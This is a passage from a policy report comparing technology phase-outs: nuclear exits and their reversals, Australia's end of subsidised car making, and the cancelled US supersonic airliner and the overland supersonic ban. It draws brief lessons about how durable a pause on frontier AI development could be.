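The regulator has since finished reviewing a plan to restart Maanshan, and the economics minister has said the plant could run again as soon as 2028 (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026)). President Lai Ching-te's DPP government has been open enough to the idea that the Kuomintang has demanded an apology for the original closures. In a new referendum on 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters backed a return to nuclear power. The vote does not repeal the phase-out goal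 or authorise a restart (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026)), and the cabinet responded by promising to speed up renewables.

### Exits still in force

The Swiss government and parliament decided to leave nuclear power in May 2011, two months after Fukushima. Voters approved the policy in 2017, and a ban on new plants took effect on 1 January 2018. Switzerland set no closing dates for its existing reactors, which may run as long as they are safe. The four that remain supply about a third of the country's electricity. A fifth closed in 2019 because its owner no longer thought it worth the investment.

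In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban. The Greens, Social Democrats and Green Liberals then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, which required 50,000. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*, the vote will take place on 28 February 2027.

Under a schedule agreed in 2019, Spain would close four of its seven reactors by the end of 2030 and the other three by 2035. None has closed yet. The two reactors at Almaraz were due to stop in October 2027 and October 2028, but in August 2026 the government extended both to June 2030. The nuclear regulator had approved that date in 2020, and the government had shortened the licence to fit the schedule, so a ministerial order was enough to lengthen it again. The ministry insisted that the final date of 2035 had not changed (World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended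 operation of Almaraz plant* (2026)).

Whether Spain's phase-out survives depends on the next government. Spain's conservative parties won the general election of 29 November 2026, and El Plural's *Almaraz reabre la batalla nuclear* (2026) had reported that the two main ones, PP and Vox, backed the Almaraz extension. The election was mostly about other things, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). The article also quotes a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist who defended the phase-out in 2024 by pointing to Germany: "They're the leading economy in Europe. We are following them." Support based on another country's example can weaken if that country comes to regret its decision, as Merz says Germany should.

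### How long they lasted

The table counts from the decision to exit until the decision that undid it, or until early December 2026 if nothing has.

| Country | Exit decided | Exit undone | Time in force | Reactors closed under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | March 1980 | June 2010 | 30 years | 2 of 12 |
| Italy, first exit | November 1987 | July 2009 | almost 22 years | all |
| Belgium | January 2003 | May 2025 | 22 years | 3 of 7 |
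| Italy, second exit | June 2011 | September 2026 | 15 years | none left to close |
| Taiwan | 2016 | partly, May 2025 | about 9 years | 6 of 6, the last within days of the change |
| South Korea | June 2017 | July 2022 | 5 years | 1 early |
| Switzerland | January 2018 (ban in force) | vote due February 2027 | almost 9 years so far | none required |
| Spain | 2019 | no | about 7 years so far | none |

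The five nuclear phase-outs that have clearly been reversed lasted a median of about 22 years. That figure is a poor forecast for a new phase-out, because it includes only countries that reversed theirs. Austria voted in 1978 not to switch on its only finished nuclear plant, and its ban still stands after 48 years.

How long a phase-out policy was in force is also a poor guide to how much nuclear power a country went without. Sweden's policy lasted the longest, at 30 years, but for most of that time the country ran more reactors than on the day of the vote. Italy has produced no nuclear power since 1990 at the latest, and it will produce none for several more years whatever the new decrees allow. Taiwan could go without nuclear power for about three years.

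### What changed minds

Politicians who want nuclear power back usually mention energy prices, security of supply, the climate and, more recently, data centres. Most of these arguments are reasonable, but not all of them fit the timing of the reversals.

High energy prices are a plausible reason for the decisions to keep existing reactors open. Belgium began negotiating its extension after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the Spanish ministry cited the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East to justify the Almaraz order. Prices explain the repeals less well. Sweden's came 12 years before the invasion of Ukraine, and Yoon was already promising to drop South Korea's phase-out policy before the invasion. In Taiwan, the state utility's gas costs had risen more than NT$70 billion above prewar levels by the end of August 2026, and business groups were calling for a faster restart (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan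 industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). That may have helped the November referendum, but the legislature had changed the licence rules 15 months before those figures. Italy's 2009 law followed a record oil price in 2008, so an earlier price shock may have mattered there.

Security of supply explains more of what has happened since 2022. Sweden's energy minister, Ebba Busch, said the country could not be "dependent on the weather or on foreign powers" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors*). But dependence alone doesn't seem to be enough to reverse a phase-out. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that Italy has long relied heavily on imported energy, including electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants. Italians knew this when they rejected nuclear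 power again in 2011, but the war made the same imports look riskier.

Climate policy alone is a weak explanation for the reversals, since several governments chose to phase out nuclear power after committing to cut emissions. Spain agreed its closure schedule four years after the Paris climate agreement and expected renewables to replace the lost power. The climate argument for keeping reactors was stronger in Sweden, which burned little fossil fuel for electricity and would have found it hard to replace its reactors without burning more.

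Politicians cited power demand from AI and data centres only in the latest cases. The Taiwanese opposition pointed to the needs of the semiconductor and AI industries, and Meloni's government expects data centres to add to electricity demand. Both also had other reasons. The argument came too late to have influenced Sweden and South Korea, or Belgium's 2022 decision to extend two reactors.

A change in who held power best fits the timing of the repeals. Every repeal in the table followed an election that brought in a new government or, in Taiwan, a new majority in the legislature. Parties that supported an exit have sometimes postponed closures under pressure, as Spain's Socialists did in 2026 and a Belgian coalition that included the Greens did in 2022, but they have left repeal to their opponents. Elections don't explain why voters had become willing to accept nuclear power again. Fading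 fear of accidents is probably part of the reason. Sweden, Italy and Switzerland all decided to exit within two years of a major accident, and the Italian vote of 2011 shows how quickly a new accident can undo a return to nuclear power.

### Why some people still defend them

The Swiss campaigners against new reactors argue that the reactors would cost billions, make the country dependent on foreign energy and hold back renewables. Sweden's experience supports them on cost. Companies there have been allowed to replace old reactors since 2011, and the current plans depend on the state to lend money, guarantee prices and hold shares. Even the Swedish minister who announced the Videberg deal called new nuclear power "expensive and complicated".

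The point about dependence is less convincing. Switzerland would have to import nuclear fuel, but its phase-out strategy expected more imported electricity and fossil fuel for a time. The business alliance on the other side answers that lifting the ban would let the country consider a project without committing anyone to build one. That is true, so a "yes" in February might change very little for years.

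These arguments are about new reactors and are much weaker against keeping a safe plant that is already paid for. That may be why the Spanish government could extend Almaraz and still describe renewables and storage as the lasting solution.

### What kept the reactors off

Phase-out laws were easy to undo, but undoing them did not always keep reactors open. Two votes reversed the phase-out in Sweden, and a new president was enough in South Korea. In Belgium and Taiwan, reactors closed even after the legal requirement had gone, because their licences had expired or their owners had made other plans. A phase-out law discourages owners from paying for upgrades and safety studies, and after some years the missing work keeps a plant closed even if parliament changes its mind. The Belgian government evidently understands this, since it stopped the dismantling before it had agreed to buy the plants.

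Building new reactors takes even longer. If Videberg Kraft keeps to its timetable, Sweden's first new reactor will start about 25 years after parliament allowed it and 50 years after the last one started. A phase-out can therefore interrupt a technology for decades even if the law behind it doesn't last, but mostly because reactors are slow to build and people are reluctant to pay for them. A paused AI laboratory could restart far sooner, so a long delay in AI would depend much more on the ban on new models staying in force.

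## Australia's decision to stop subsidising car makers

Australia stopped mass-producing cars in October 2017, although no law required it to. Ford, Toyota and Holden, the Australian subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had relied on tariffs and subsidies for decades. Between May 2013 and February 2014 all three announced they would close their plants, and the federal government declined to pay them to stay. The Conversation's *Ford workers willing but unlikely to find decent jobs* called the industry "strategically-important" and said that Australia had never lost a whole industry of that kind so quickly. The question was whether the industry was worth what it cost, not whether car plants were dangerous, as many people think nuclear reactors are.

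### How much the industry received

The industry's main protection was once the tariff on imported cars, which was still about 45% in 1988. Governments cut it by 2.5 percentage points a year until 2000, then by 5 points in both 2005 and 2010, to 5%. The Productivity Commission's *Australia’s Automotive Manufacturing Industry* (2014), a report by the government's independent economic advisers, describes how subsidies grew as tariffs fell. A five-year scheme began in 2001. Ministers extended it to 2015 but replaced it early, in 2011, with the Automotive Transformation Scheme, which was due to run until 2020. The new scheme paid companies cash for research and new equipment, and also paid car makers for production. Governments described each scheme as temporary help for an industry that would soon stand on its own.

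The Commission put the total assistance between 1997 and 2012 at about $30 billion (Australian dollars throughout), or nearly $2 billion a year. Much of this was not government spending, because the figure includes tariffs, which let the companies charge buyers more. The industry's association put direct government funding at about $500 million a year. Few industries received as much assistance for their size. In 2011–12 it equalled 9.4% of the value that car making would have added without it, compared with 3.8% for the rest of manufacturing and 0.3% for mining.

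### The three announcements

Ford announced in May 2013 that it would stop making cars in Australia by October 2016. A Labor government was still in office and had recently given the company $34 million towards future investment.

Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the election that September. In October his treasurer, Joe Hockey, asked the Commission to review all public support for the industry and report by the end of March 2014. The new government planned to cut $500 million from the Automotive Transformation Scheme over four years. The United States had bailed out GM in 2009, but Abbott's government offered no rescue. *Australia mourns the end of its car manufacturing industry* (2017) reports that some Australians blamed this refusal for the industry's end.

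GM announced on 11 December 2013, before the Commission had reported, that it would stop production by the end of 2017. The announcement followed days of speculation and, as Gollan, Bendemra and colleagues noted, calls from the federal government for Holden to clarify its intentions. Holden's head, Mike Devereux, told reporters that the business case for making cars in Australia was "simply not viable", according to DW's *GM to withdraw from Australia* (2013). Toyota followed on 10 February 2014, ten days after the Commission had published a draft in which it argued against special help for the industry.

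The Commission finished its report too late to recommend saving the industry. It advised the government to keep the scheme going until the plants closed, because ending it at once might bring the closures forward and put more people out of work at the same time. In 2013 the government had trimmed the car makers' subsidies and refused to add to them, but it had not ended them.

Ford closed its plants at Broadmeadows and Geelong on 7 October 2016. Toyota's Altona plant closed on 3 October 2017, and Holden's assembly plant at Elizabeth, near Adelaide, closed on 20 October.

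### Whether the government had a choice

Australian car plants were much too small. Most analysts told the Commission that a competitive assembly plant needed to build at least 200,000 to 300,000 cars a year. In 2012 Toyota built just over 100,000 in Australia, Holden just over 80,000 and Ford fewer than 40,000. They could not easily sell more at home, where 66 brands competed for about a million sales a year. Exporting had become harder too, because the Australian dollar had risen about 42% since 2000 against the currencies of Australia's trading partners.

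Holden said a car cost $3,750 more to build in Australia than at some other GM plants. Local wages and other inputs accounted for $2,000 of this, Australian parts for $1,500 and the shipping of imported parts for $250. General Motors announced the closure in *GM to Transition to a National Sales Company in Australia and New Zealand* (2013). It blamed a "perfect storm" of the strong dollar, high costs and a small market, and presented the closure as part of a worldwide effort to improve its results. Car makers were also closing expensive plants in the United States and Europe.

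These pressures would have hurt the industry under any government. Mitsubishi closed its last Australian plant in 2008, when subsidies were generous, and Ford decided to leave before Abbott took office. Beer, Weller and colleagues conclude in *Just transitions in the Australian automotive sector?* (2024) that the withdrawal of subsidies and tariffs played "a relatively small role".

That is probably right for the industry as a whole, but less clearly for Holden. During 2013 its workers agreed to a wage freeze and 16 more minutes of production a day, and the federal government had committed $215 million to its investment plans. Holden told the Commission that its Australian plants could not compete without public assistance, so it evidently thought the size of the assistance mattered. Holden's departure also made Toyota's position worse. Ford and Holden together built about half of Australia's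 cars, and parts makers that lost those orders would have had to spread their fixed costs over far fewer parts.

A larger subsidy might have kept Holden, and perhaps Toyota, for some years. The Commission roughly estimated that paying $3,750 for each of the 220,000 cars built in 2012 would have cost $825 million a year on top of existing support, not counting any extra help for parts makers. The cost would have grown if imported cars had kept getting cheaper. Australia was rich enough to afford this, so the exit was partly a choice, but keeping the companies would have meant paying more every year.

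### The case for keeping the industry

Unions, parts makers and the South Australian government argued that the plants benefited the country in ways beyond the cars they made. Workers who trained there took their skills to other companies. The Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union said the industry spent almost $700 million a year on research and development, more than any other part of manufacturing. The parts makers' federation said its know-how also helped mining, aerospace, defence and health care.

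The Commission accepted that other industries benefited, but doubted that they would lose much if the subsidies ended. Its main example was lean manufacturing, Toyota's method of cutting wasted time and materials. Toyota taught the method to its Australian suppliers, and companies in other industries copied it. But companies also use it in countries where Toyota has no plants, so Australians would probably have learned it anyway. The Commission also cited an earlier review, which found that nearly three quarters of the later patents citing Australian car industry patents came from the car industry itself or from makers of machinery and equipment. This suggests that the knowledge did not spread very far.

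Holden claimed that each dollar of aid produced $18 of economic activity, and Toyota claimed $20. The Commission replied that almost every business pays wages and buys supplies, mostly without special subsidies, and that the same money would circulate if the government spent it on health or education. This objection seems decisive, because the companies' figures leave out whatever the money would otherwise have paid for.

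Supporters also said that every country with a car industry subsidises it, and that Australia gave comparatively little. One study for the industry put budget support in 2009 at US$18 per Australian, against US$265 per American. The consultancy Autopolis reworked the figures, counting only the benefit of a government loan to the borrower, not the full amount lent, and dividing the total by the number of cars built. On that basis, support was US$1,885 per car in Australia and US$166 in the United States. The Commission thought such comparisons were too fragile to guide policy, and also irrelevant, since another country's expensive subsidy is no reason for Australia to pay one.

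The Commission's answer on defence was less complete. Governments were considering military and shipbuilding projects as a source of work for the affected regions, and the Commission said they should approve such projects only if the whole country would benefit. This addresses defence spending as a way to create jobs, but not whether a country should pay to keep factories it might need in a war. Australia's car plants would have been unreliable in a war, however, because they depended heavily on imported parts. Local parts made up about half of the Holden Commodore and only 25% to 30% of the smaller Cruze, so a blockade would soon have interrupted production.

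### How many jobs went

The Commission expected up to 40,000 people to lose their jobs, and the government's estimate in 2014 was 27,500. The Conversation reported projections of 40,000 to 200,000. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *The Transition of the Australian Car Manufacturing Sector* (2020) puts the actual number at about 14,000.

The forecasts were too high mainly because more suppliers survived than expected. Of the about 215 suppliers the government had counted, fewer than a quarter had closed by May 2019. The rest had more than three years to find other customers, though some survived only by cutting staff. The car makers also kept more of their design, engineering and sales staff than forecasters had first assumed.

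### What happened to the workers

In the department's figures, about 71% of the retrenched workers surveyed had work, and only a little over half of those jobs were full-time. Ministers overstated the result in 2019 when they announced that more than four out of five retrenched workers were back in employment (Australian Government's *Report on automotive outcomes and best practice revealed*). The department's employment rate was 85%, but it counted only people still in the job market, and 17% of those surveyed had left it to retire, study or take a break. The 71% share is close to the Commission's forecast that about two thirds of retrenched manufacturing workers would find work within a year.

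The surveys also had gaps. The response rate averaged 74% among the car makers' former employees, but among supplier workers who had registered for help, only 325 of 1,440 completed the final survey in one programme and 495 of 1,624 in another. When the consultants combined surveys, they gave each one equal weight, however many people had answered it.

Tax records give a better picture than surveys because they do not depend on who responds. *Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, de New and Johnston, 2025) linked tax, welfare and health records for 4,115 manual workers who were in the car industry near the plants in 2010–11. It matched each one with somebody in the same occupation who worked in construction or another branch of manufacturing, in the same two states but away from the plants. A forklift driver at a car plant might be matched with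 one at a drinks factory. The paper then compared how the two groups' jobs and pay changed up to 2021–22. These had followed similar trends in both groups before the announcements, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the closures.

| Group | Largest fall in employment | Fall in pay, 2017–18 | Fall in pay, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-skilled workers | 7.4 points | 36% | 20% |
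| Older lower-skilled workers | 11.5 points | 44% | nearly 30% |
| Higher-skilled workers | 4.6 points | 16% | 9% |
| Younger higher-skilled workers | no clear fall | 7% | none |

The pay figures cover only people who still had a salary, so they leave out those who lost the most. They may also understate the harm to people who were laid off, because the records do not identify employers and the figures probably include some car workers who kept their jobs. Older assemblers who had found new work were still earning nearly a third less five years later, while young electricians had usually seen their pay recover within two years.

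The workers' use of mental health care did not rise, and lower-skilled workers took fewer drugs for depression, anxiety and sleep than matched workers did. Abayasekara and colleagues suggest that counselling may have helped, as may the fact that workers went through the closures together. Both explanations are hard to test because their data do not include employer-provided counselling.

A separate team surveyed displaced workers in five rounds from 2020 to 2024 and collected 4,261 responses, according to Tampere University's *A longitudinal dataset of retrenched automotive workers in Australia published*. Using the first three rounds, Beer and colleagues found that former car workers had re-established themselves in the labour market, but criticised governments for caring more about how many people found jobs than about how good the jobs were, and for neglecting the surrounding communities.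 People who lived near the plants felt that neither governments nor the industry had shown the leadership they expected. The regional damage was limited because car workers made up less than 2% of employed residents in every region of Australia. The share was higher in Playford, an area within northern Adelaide, at 3.4%, and unemployment there was already high.

### What the transition cost

Governments and the car makers offered about $380 million in support. The largest part was a federal Growth Fund of $155 million, to which Holden and Toyota contributed $15 million each. It set aside:

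- $90 million for investment in other kinds of manufacturing
- $30 million to train Holden and Toyota workers and have their skills certified
- $20 million to help suppliers find new markets
- $15 million for intensive job-search help

Ford's workers had a separate federal programme of $5.25 million. Victoria and South Australia paid for training and advice for supplier workers, and Geelong and northern Melbourne had regional investment funds. The Commission had advised against such funds because earlier ones had not noticeably improved employment in the regions they targeted.

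The companies' redundancy payments mattered more to most workers. They were typically $80,000 to $117,000 each, according to Abayasekara and colleagues, and included four weeks' pay for each year of service. The car makers also opened advice centres inside their plants. The department reports that quality and attendance at Holden improved after the closure announcement, and Holden credited the improvement to the support it gave its staff.

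It is hard to tell how much difference the programmes made. Mitsubishi closed its last plant in 2008 with about two months' notice. A year later, 34% of the workers surveyed had full-time jobs and more than 30% had left the workforce. Workers in the later closures seem to have done better, but the surveys and the job market were different. *Plant closures in Australia's automotive industry* (2022) compared the later closures with an earlier one and found "remarkable similarities" in employment outcomes, but Beer and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that the later workers did decidedly better.

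Even if the programmes achieved little, they were cheap compared with keeping the plants open. The whole $380 million was less than half the extra subsidy that the Commission's example implied for a single year. That subsidy would have cost about $59,000 a year for each of the 14,000 jobs lost.

### Why the plants stayed closed

The exit has lasted without anyone enforcing it. Anyone may still build cars in Australia, and a few small specialist manufacturers do, but mass production isn't profitable. Some of the skills remained after the plants closed. Ford still employed about 2,000 people in Victoria in 2020, many of them in design and engineering, but GM announced that year that it would close Holden's design operations and retire the brand.

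Car buyers had little reason to want the plants back. Only about one in eight cars sold in Australia in 2012 was made there, and dealers could immediately replace those with imports. Cheap foreign cars made the exit easier, and Australia did not need any other country to stop making cars.

Withdrawing subsidies would not stop frontier AI development. Australia's car makers no longer wanted to run their plants on their own money, so the government could end the industry by refusing to subsidise it. AI companies have investors eager to fund the next model, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to forbid the work.

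## The cancelled American supersonic airliner

From 1963 to 1971 the United States spent nearly $1 billion developing a supersonic airliner. Congress then cut off the money, although the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership were already flying their own. Like Australia's car plants, the project depended on public money, so Congress could end it by refusing to pay. The motives were more mixed than in Australia, because many Americans also objected to the noise. In 1973 the government went further and banned civil supersonic flight over land.

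### Why Washington wanted a supersonic airliner

By the late 1950s jet airliners flew twice as fast as the propeller aircraft they were replacing, and people in aviation expected the next generation to fly faster than sound. Soviet successes in space had made Americans anxious about losing their technical lead. In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build a supersonic airliner, the Concorde, and the Soviet Union soon began work on another, the Tupolev Tu-144. In June 1963 Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, and President Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic transport, or SST.

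In their case history *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel write that officials feared foreign dominance of the market would damage American prestige and one of the country's strongest industries. It would also worsen the balance of payments, because American airlines would be sending dollars abroad for aircraft. Officials seemed to realise that the technology was premature and might be bad for airlines and the environment, but they saw no way to stay out while other countries went ahead. Primack and von Hippel compare this reasoning to the nuclear arms race, and people now reason about AI in much the same way.

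The SST had little military value. The announcement reassured the Air Force, which had recently lost its B-70 supersonic bomber programme, that work on large supersonic aircraft would continue. But the armed forces already had supersonic technology, so a government panel concluded in 1969 that the SST would probably have only a small effect on the aerospace industry.

The economic case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for a supersonic transport programme. Kennedy told Congress that the project faced three main dangers: engineers might not solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not cover its costs, and its sonic booms might disturb the public too much. The proposal included points at which the government could change or stop the project.

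### Sonic booms and the Oklahoma City tests

An aircraft creates pressure waves that spread at the speed of sound. If it flies faster than that, it outruns these waves, and they merge into shock waves that trail behind it in a cone. Where the cone meets the ground, the air pressure jumps, falls below normal, and then jumps back to normal when the shock wave from the tail arrives. People there hear a bang, or two in quick succession.

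The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, so people far from any airport hear it. NASA's *Quieting the Boom*, a history of sonic boom research, gives a rule of thumb that the affected strip is about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. By that rule, the boom from one flight from New York to Los Angeles at 60,000 feet would reach roughly 150,000 square miles.

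Engineers measure a boom by how much it raises air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal air pressure is about 2,116 psf, so a boom of 1.5 psf raises it by less than 0.1 per cent, but the boom is loud because the change is so sudden.

The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the SST project, wanted to know whether people would put up with this every day. From February to July 1964 military aircraft flew over Oklahoma City eight times a day and produced 1,253 booms. Interviewers from the University of Chicago questioned almost 3,000 adults three times each. They described their work as a general survey of life in the area, so that people would not know it was about the booms. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported these results:

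| | First 11 weeks | Next 8 weeks | Last 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average boom under the flight path | 1.13 psf | 1.23 psf | 1.60 psf |
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could live with eight booms a day indefinitely | over 90% | 81% | 73% |

As Borsky stressed, the overwhelming majority felt they could learn to live with the booms, but annoyance was growing, which was discouraging for the FAA. He attributed this mainly to the stronger booms, though he allowed that people might also have been getting more tired of them.

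The test conditions were also favourable. There were no booms at night, and almost a third of the residents had personal or family connections with aviation, although Borsky found that these ties did not seem to affect their reactions. Beliefs about the project mattered much more. At the end, 92% of people who thought the SST essential, local booms unavoidable and the damage imaginary could still accept the booms, compared with only 57% of those with the least favourable beliefs. The FAA therefore needed people to keep believing in the aircraft as well as get used to the noise.

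More than 40% of residents thought the booms had damaged their homes, though instruments in test houses recorded no significant damage. People filed over 15,000 complaints and almost 5,000 damage claims. Payments and awards totaled $218,000. The FAA had considered a similar test with night flights over another city but never carried it out.

### Boeing's 2707

Aircraft makers would not develop an SST without federal money, and the government eventually agreed to pay 90% of the development cost. On 31 December 1966 the FAA chose Boeing to build the airframe and General Electric to build the engines. Boeing's aircraft, the 2707, was designed to cruise at about 1,800 miles per hour, 2.7 times the speed of sound. Concorde flew at about twice the speed of sound and could use aluminium. At the 2707's speed, though, friction with the air would heat the skin so much that Boeing needed titanium, which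 is more expensive and harder to work.

Boeing's winning design had a "swing wing", which pivoted outward for take-off and landing and folded back for fast flight. Boeing dropped it in October 1968 because the machinery that moved the wing was too heavy. The FAA chose to build a larger aircraft with a louder sonic boom rather than accept a less economical one or cancel the project.

| | Kennedy's objective, 1963 | Later fixed-wing design |
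|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | under 1.5 psf | 2 psf |
| Boom while accelerating | under 2 psf | 3.5 psf |
| Engine noise | no louder than existing jets | far louder to the side of the runway |

A quarter of Oklahoma City's residents had rejected booms weaker than these. Primack and von Hippel report that an administration official told the New York Times in 1966 that "we are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom". The FAA also passed over a quieter engine from Pratt and Whitney. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the White House, later told Congress that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets.

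### The campaign against it

Organised opposition began in March 1967, when two Massachusetts scientists, the physicist William Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff had read an article by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert who had argued against supersonic airliners since 1960. The League grew to about 4,000 members, and Shurcliff ran it from home on evenings and weekends. He sent about 200 newspapers press releases and "bang zone" maps of the areas that regular flights would affect. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies.

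President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969, and both were unfavourable. One concluded that a very high percentage of people would find the booms intolerable. It also rejected the trade argument, because makers could sell enough aircraft only if many more people flew abroad, and many of them would be Americans spending dollars overseas. The other review, which Garwin led, recommended ending government support for the prototypes. Nixon decided in September 1969 to continue the programme, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport, and his administration kept Garwin's report secret. He promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States.

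The fight moved to Congress, where Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin had opposed the project for years with little success. Boeing's home state, Washington, had two powerful senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, whose committees controlled spending that other senators wanted. In 1967 Magnuson boasted that he could have persuaded half of Proxmire's 19 supporters to switch sides if he had needed to.

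Environmental groups and other opponents of the SST formed a coalition in 1970. Working with aides to Senator William Fulbright, they persuaded 15 prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against it. A sixteenth, Henry Wallich, would not call for an end to federal support. He thought the country should go ahead if Concorde proved viable, though he saw a case for waiting and building a better aircraft more cheaply. The Transportation Department had sent members of Congress a map of the contracts each state could expect. The economist George Eads answered with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the issue in the Transportation Department, calculated that an SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747.

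The argument about the ozone layer came late. In May 1970 Russell Train, the head of Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic aircraft might greatly increase the water vapour in the stratosphere. The vapour could destroy some of the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Scientists later thought that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were probably the greater danger, but the best-known paper on them, by the chemist Harold Johnston, appeared only in August 1971. The vote therefore cannot have depended on settled science about ozone. But Train's testimony made the worry respectable, and it mattered more because he worked for a president who supported the aircraft.

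### The votes of 1970 and 1971

In May 1970 the House of Representatives approved more money for the airliner by 176 votes to 172. In December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the money. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023), negotiators from the two chambers agreed to keep the funding and the House accepted their deal, but the Senate blocked it on 29 December. Congress then kept the project going until March 1971, when it would vote again.

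On 18 March 1971 the House voted 217 to 204 to end funding for the airliner, and confirmed this the same day by 215 to 204, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15*. Six days later the Senate rejected, by 51 to 46, an attempt to restore $134 million for two prototypes. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that Nixon had telephoned and written to wavering senators but lost 17 Republicans, more than a third of his party's senators.

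Supporters tried once more when a new spending bill included money to wind up the contracts. On 12 May the House voted 201 to 195 to spend that money on building the aircraft instead (League of Conservation Voters, *SST II*). The Senate refused a week later by 58 to 37, a much wider margin than in March. It then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and the airlines that had invested in the project (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971). With compensation on offer, those companies had less reason to keep fighting.

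### Noise or money

Historians disagree about why the SST was cancelled. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that sonic booms were the key to the opponents' victory, and Horwitch, in *Clipped Wings*, credits a grass-roots environmental movement. According to HistoryNet, however, the Senate debate was mostly about whether the airliner made economic sense. Primack and von Hippel write that environmental worries made the SST a national issue, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

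Bad economics alone cannot explain the timing of the cancellation. The government had known about the weak business case since 1963, and Congress had kept voting for the project by large majorities, including in 1969, even though one of Nixon's critical reviews was public by then. In 1970 the economy was weak and the budget tight, and environmental campaigners made candidates for the Senate explain their votes to the public. An aide to Magnuson said afterwards that trading favours stops working once something becomes "a glaring national issue".

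The noise also made the economics worse. The FAA had based many of its sales forecasts on supersonic flights over land. If the public would not accept the booms, airlines could fly the aircraft at full speed only over the sea and would need fewer of them. Noise therefore helped make the airliner a bad investment, which a member of Congress could vote against without caring about the noise itself. Nobody can know whether Congress would have cancelled a profitable airliner that made the same noise.

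### What happened to Concorde and the Tu-144

Congress stopped the American project when foreign competition looked like a real threat. The Tu-144 had first flown in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. Sixteen airlines, many of them American, had at one point held options on 74 Concordes, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. Boeing had orders for 122 aircraft but was years behind.

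Some British officials thought their aircraft industry could not survive without a supersonic airliner, but the Labour government elected in October 1964 wanted to drop Concorde to save money. Britain's treaty with France had no clause that let either country leave, and the government's lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages in the International Court of Justice. Ministers decided to continue. Congress could stop the American project by simple majority because it had promised nothing to another country. A treaty can therefore make a state continue a project it would otherwise abandon, just as it can hold a state to a promise not to build.

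In 1962 the British and French governments expected Concorde's development to cost about £150 million to £170 million, but the final bill was well over £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy the aircraft in January 1973, and other airlines followed. The factories built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and only 14 entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. They carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its Concordes, but only because taxpayers had covered the development costs.

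The Tu-144 did worse. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, began carrying passengers on the plane in November 1977 and stopped in June 1978, after 55 passenger flights.

HistoryLink attributes 7,500 layoffs to the cancellation, at a time when Boeing was already shrinking, and General Electric announced 1,500 more, according to GE Aerospace. But the United States did not lose the market that officials had feared losing in 1963, because there was hardly any demand for supersonic airliners. Airlines around the world kept buying large subsonic jets, many of them from Boeing. Concorde may have taught British and French engineers how to work together, which would have been useful when European companies formed Airbus, but they could have learned that by building an ordinary airliner.

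After cancelling its own supersonic airliner, the United States could still make its rivals' project less valuable, because American airlines and airspace made up a large part of their market. Most countries that leave a race don't have this advantage. If the American government banned supersonic flights between American cities, Concorde's makers could not sell the plane for those routes. Fuel costs and a small cabin would probably have kept sales low anyway.

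### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the decision to surveys showing that people found the sonic booms too loud. Cancelling the SST had only ended a subsidy, and Boeing could still have built the aircraft with its own money. The ban, by contrast, applied to all civil aircraft, however they were funded.

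The rule limited speed, with no exception for quiet aircraft. A company that softened the boom still could not have sold aircraft for routes such as New York to Los Angeles, so companies had little reason to try. For this reason, *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016) argued for replacing the ban with a modest noise standard.

The ban on supersonic flight over land only partly explains why supersonic airliners disappeared. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, and hardly any airline wanted it even for that. The ban kept companies from finding out whether a quieter, more efficient aircraft could do better over land. This made little difference at first, because nobody was ready to build such an aircraft in the 1970s, but it probably mattered more as engineers learned how to shape an aircraft to soften its sonic boom.

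On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to take steps to repeal the ban within 180 days. The order declares that supersonic flight is now "safe, sustainable, and commercially viable" (White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*). The FAA had made the ban itself, and according to slides from the National Academies, repealing it doesn't require a vote in Congress because Congress had already given the agency authority over aircraft noise and sonic booms.

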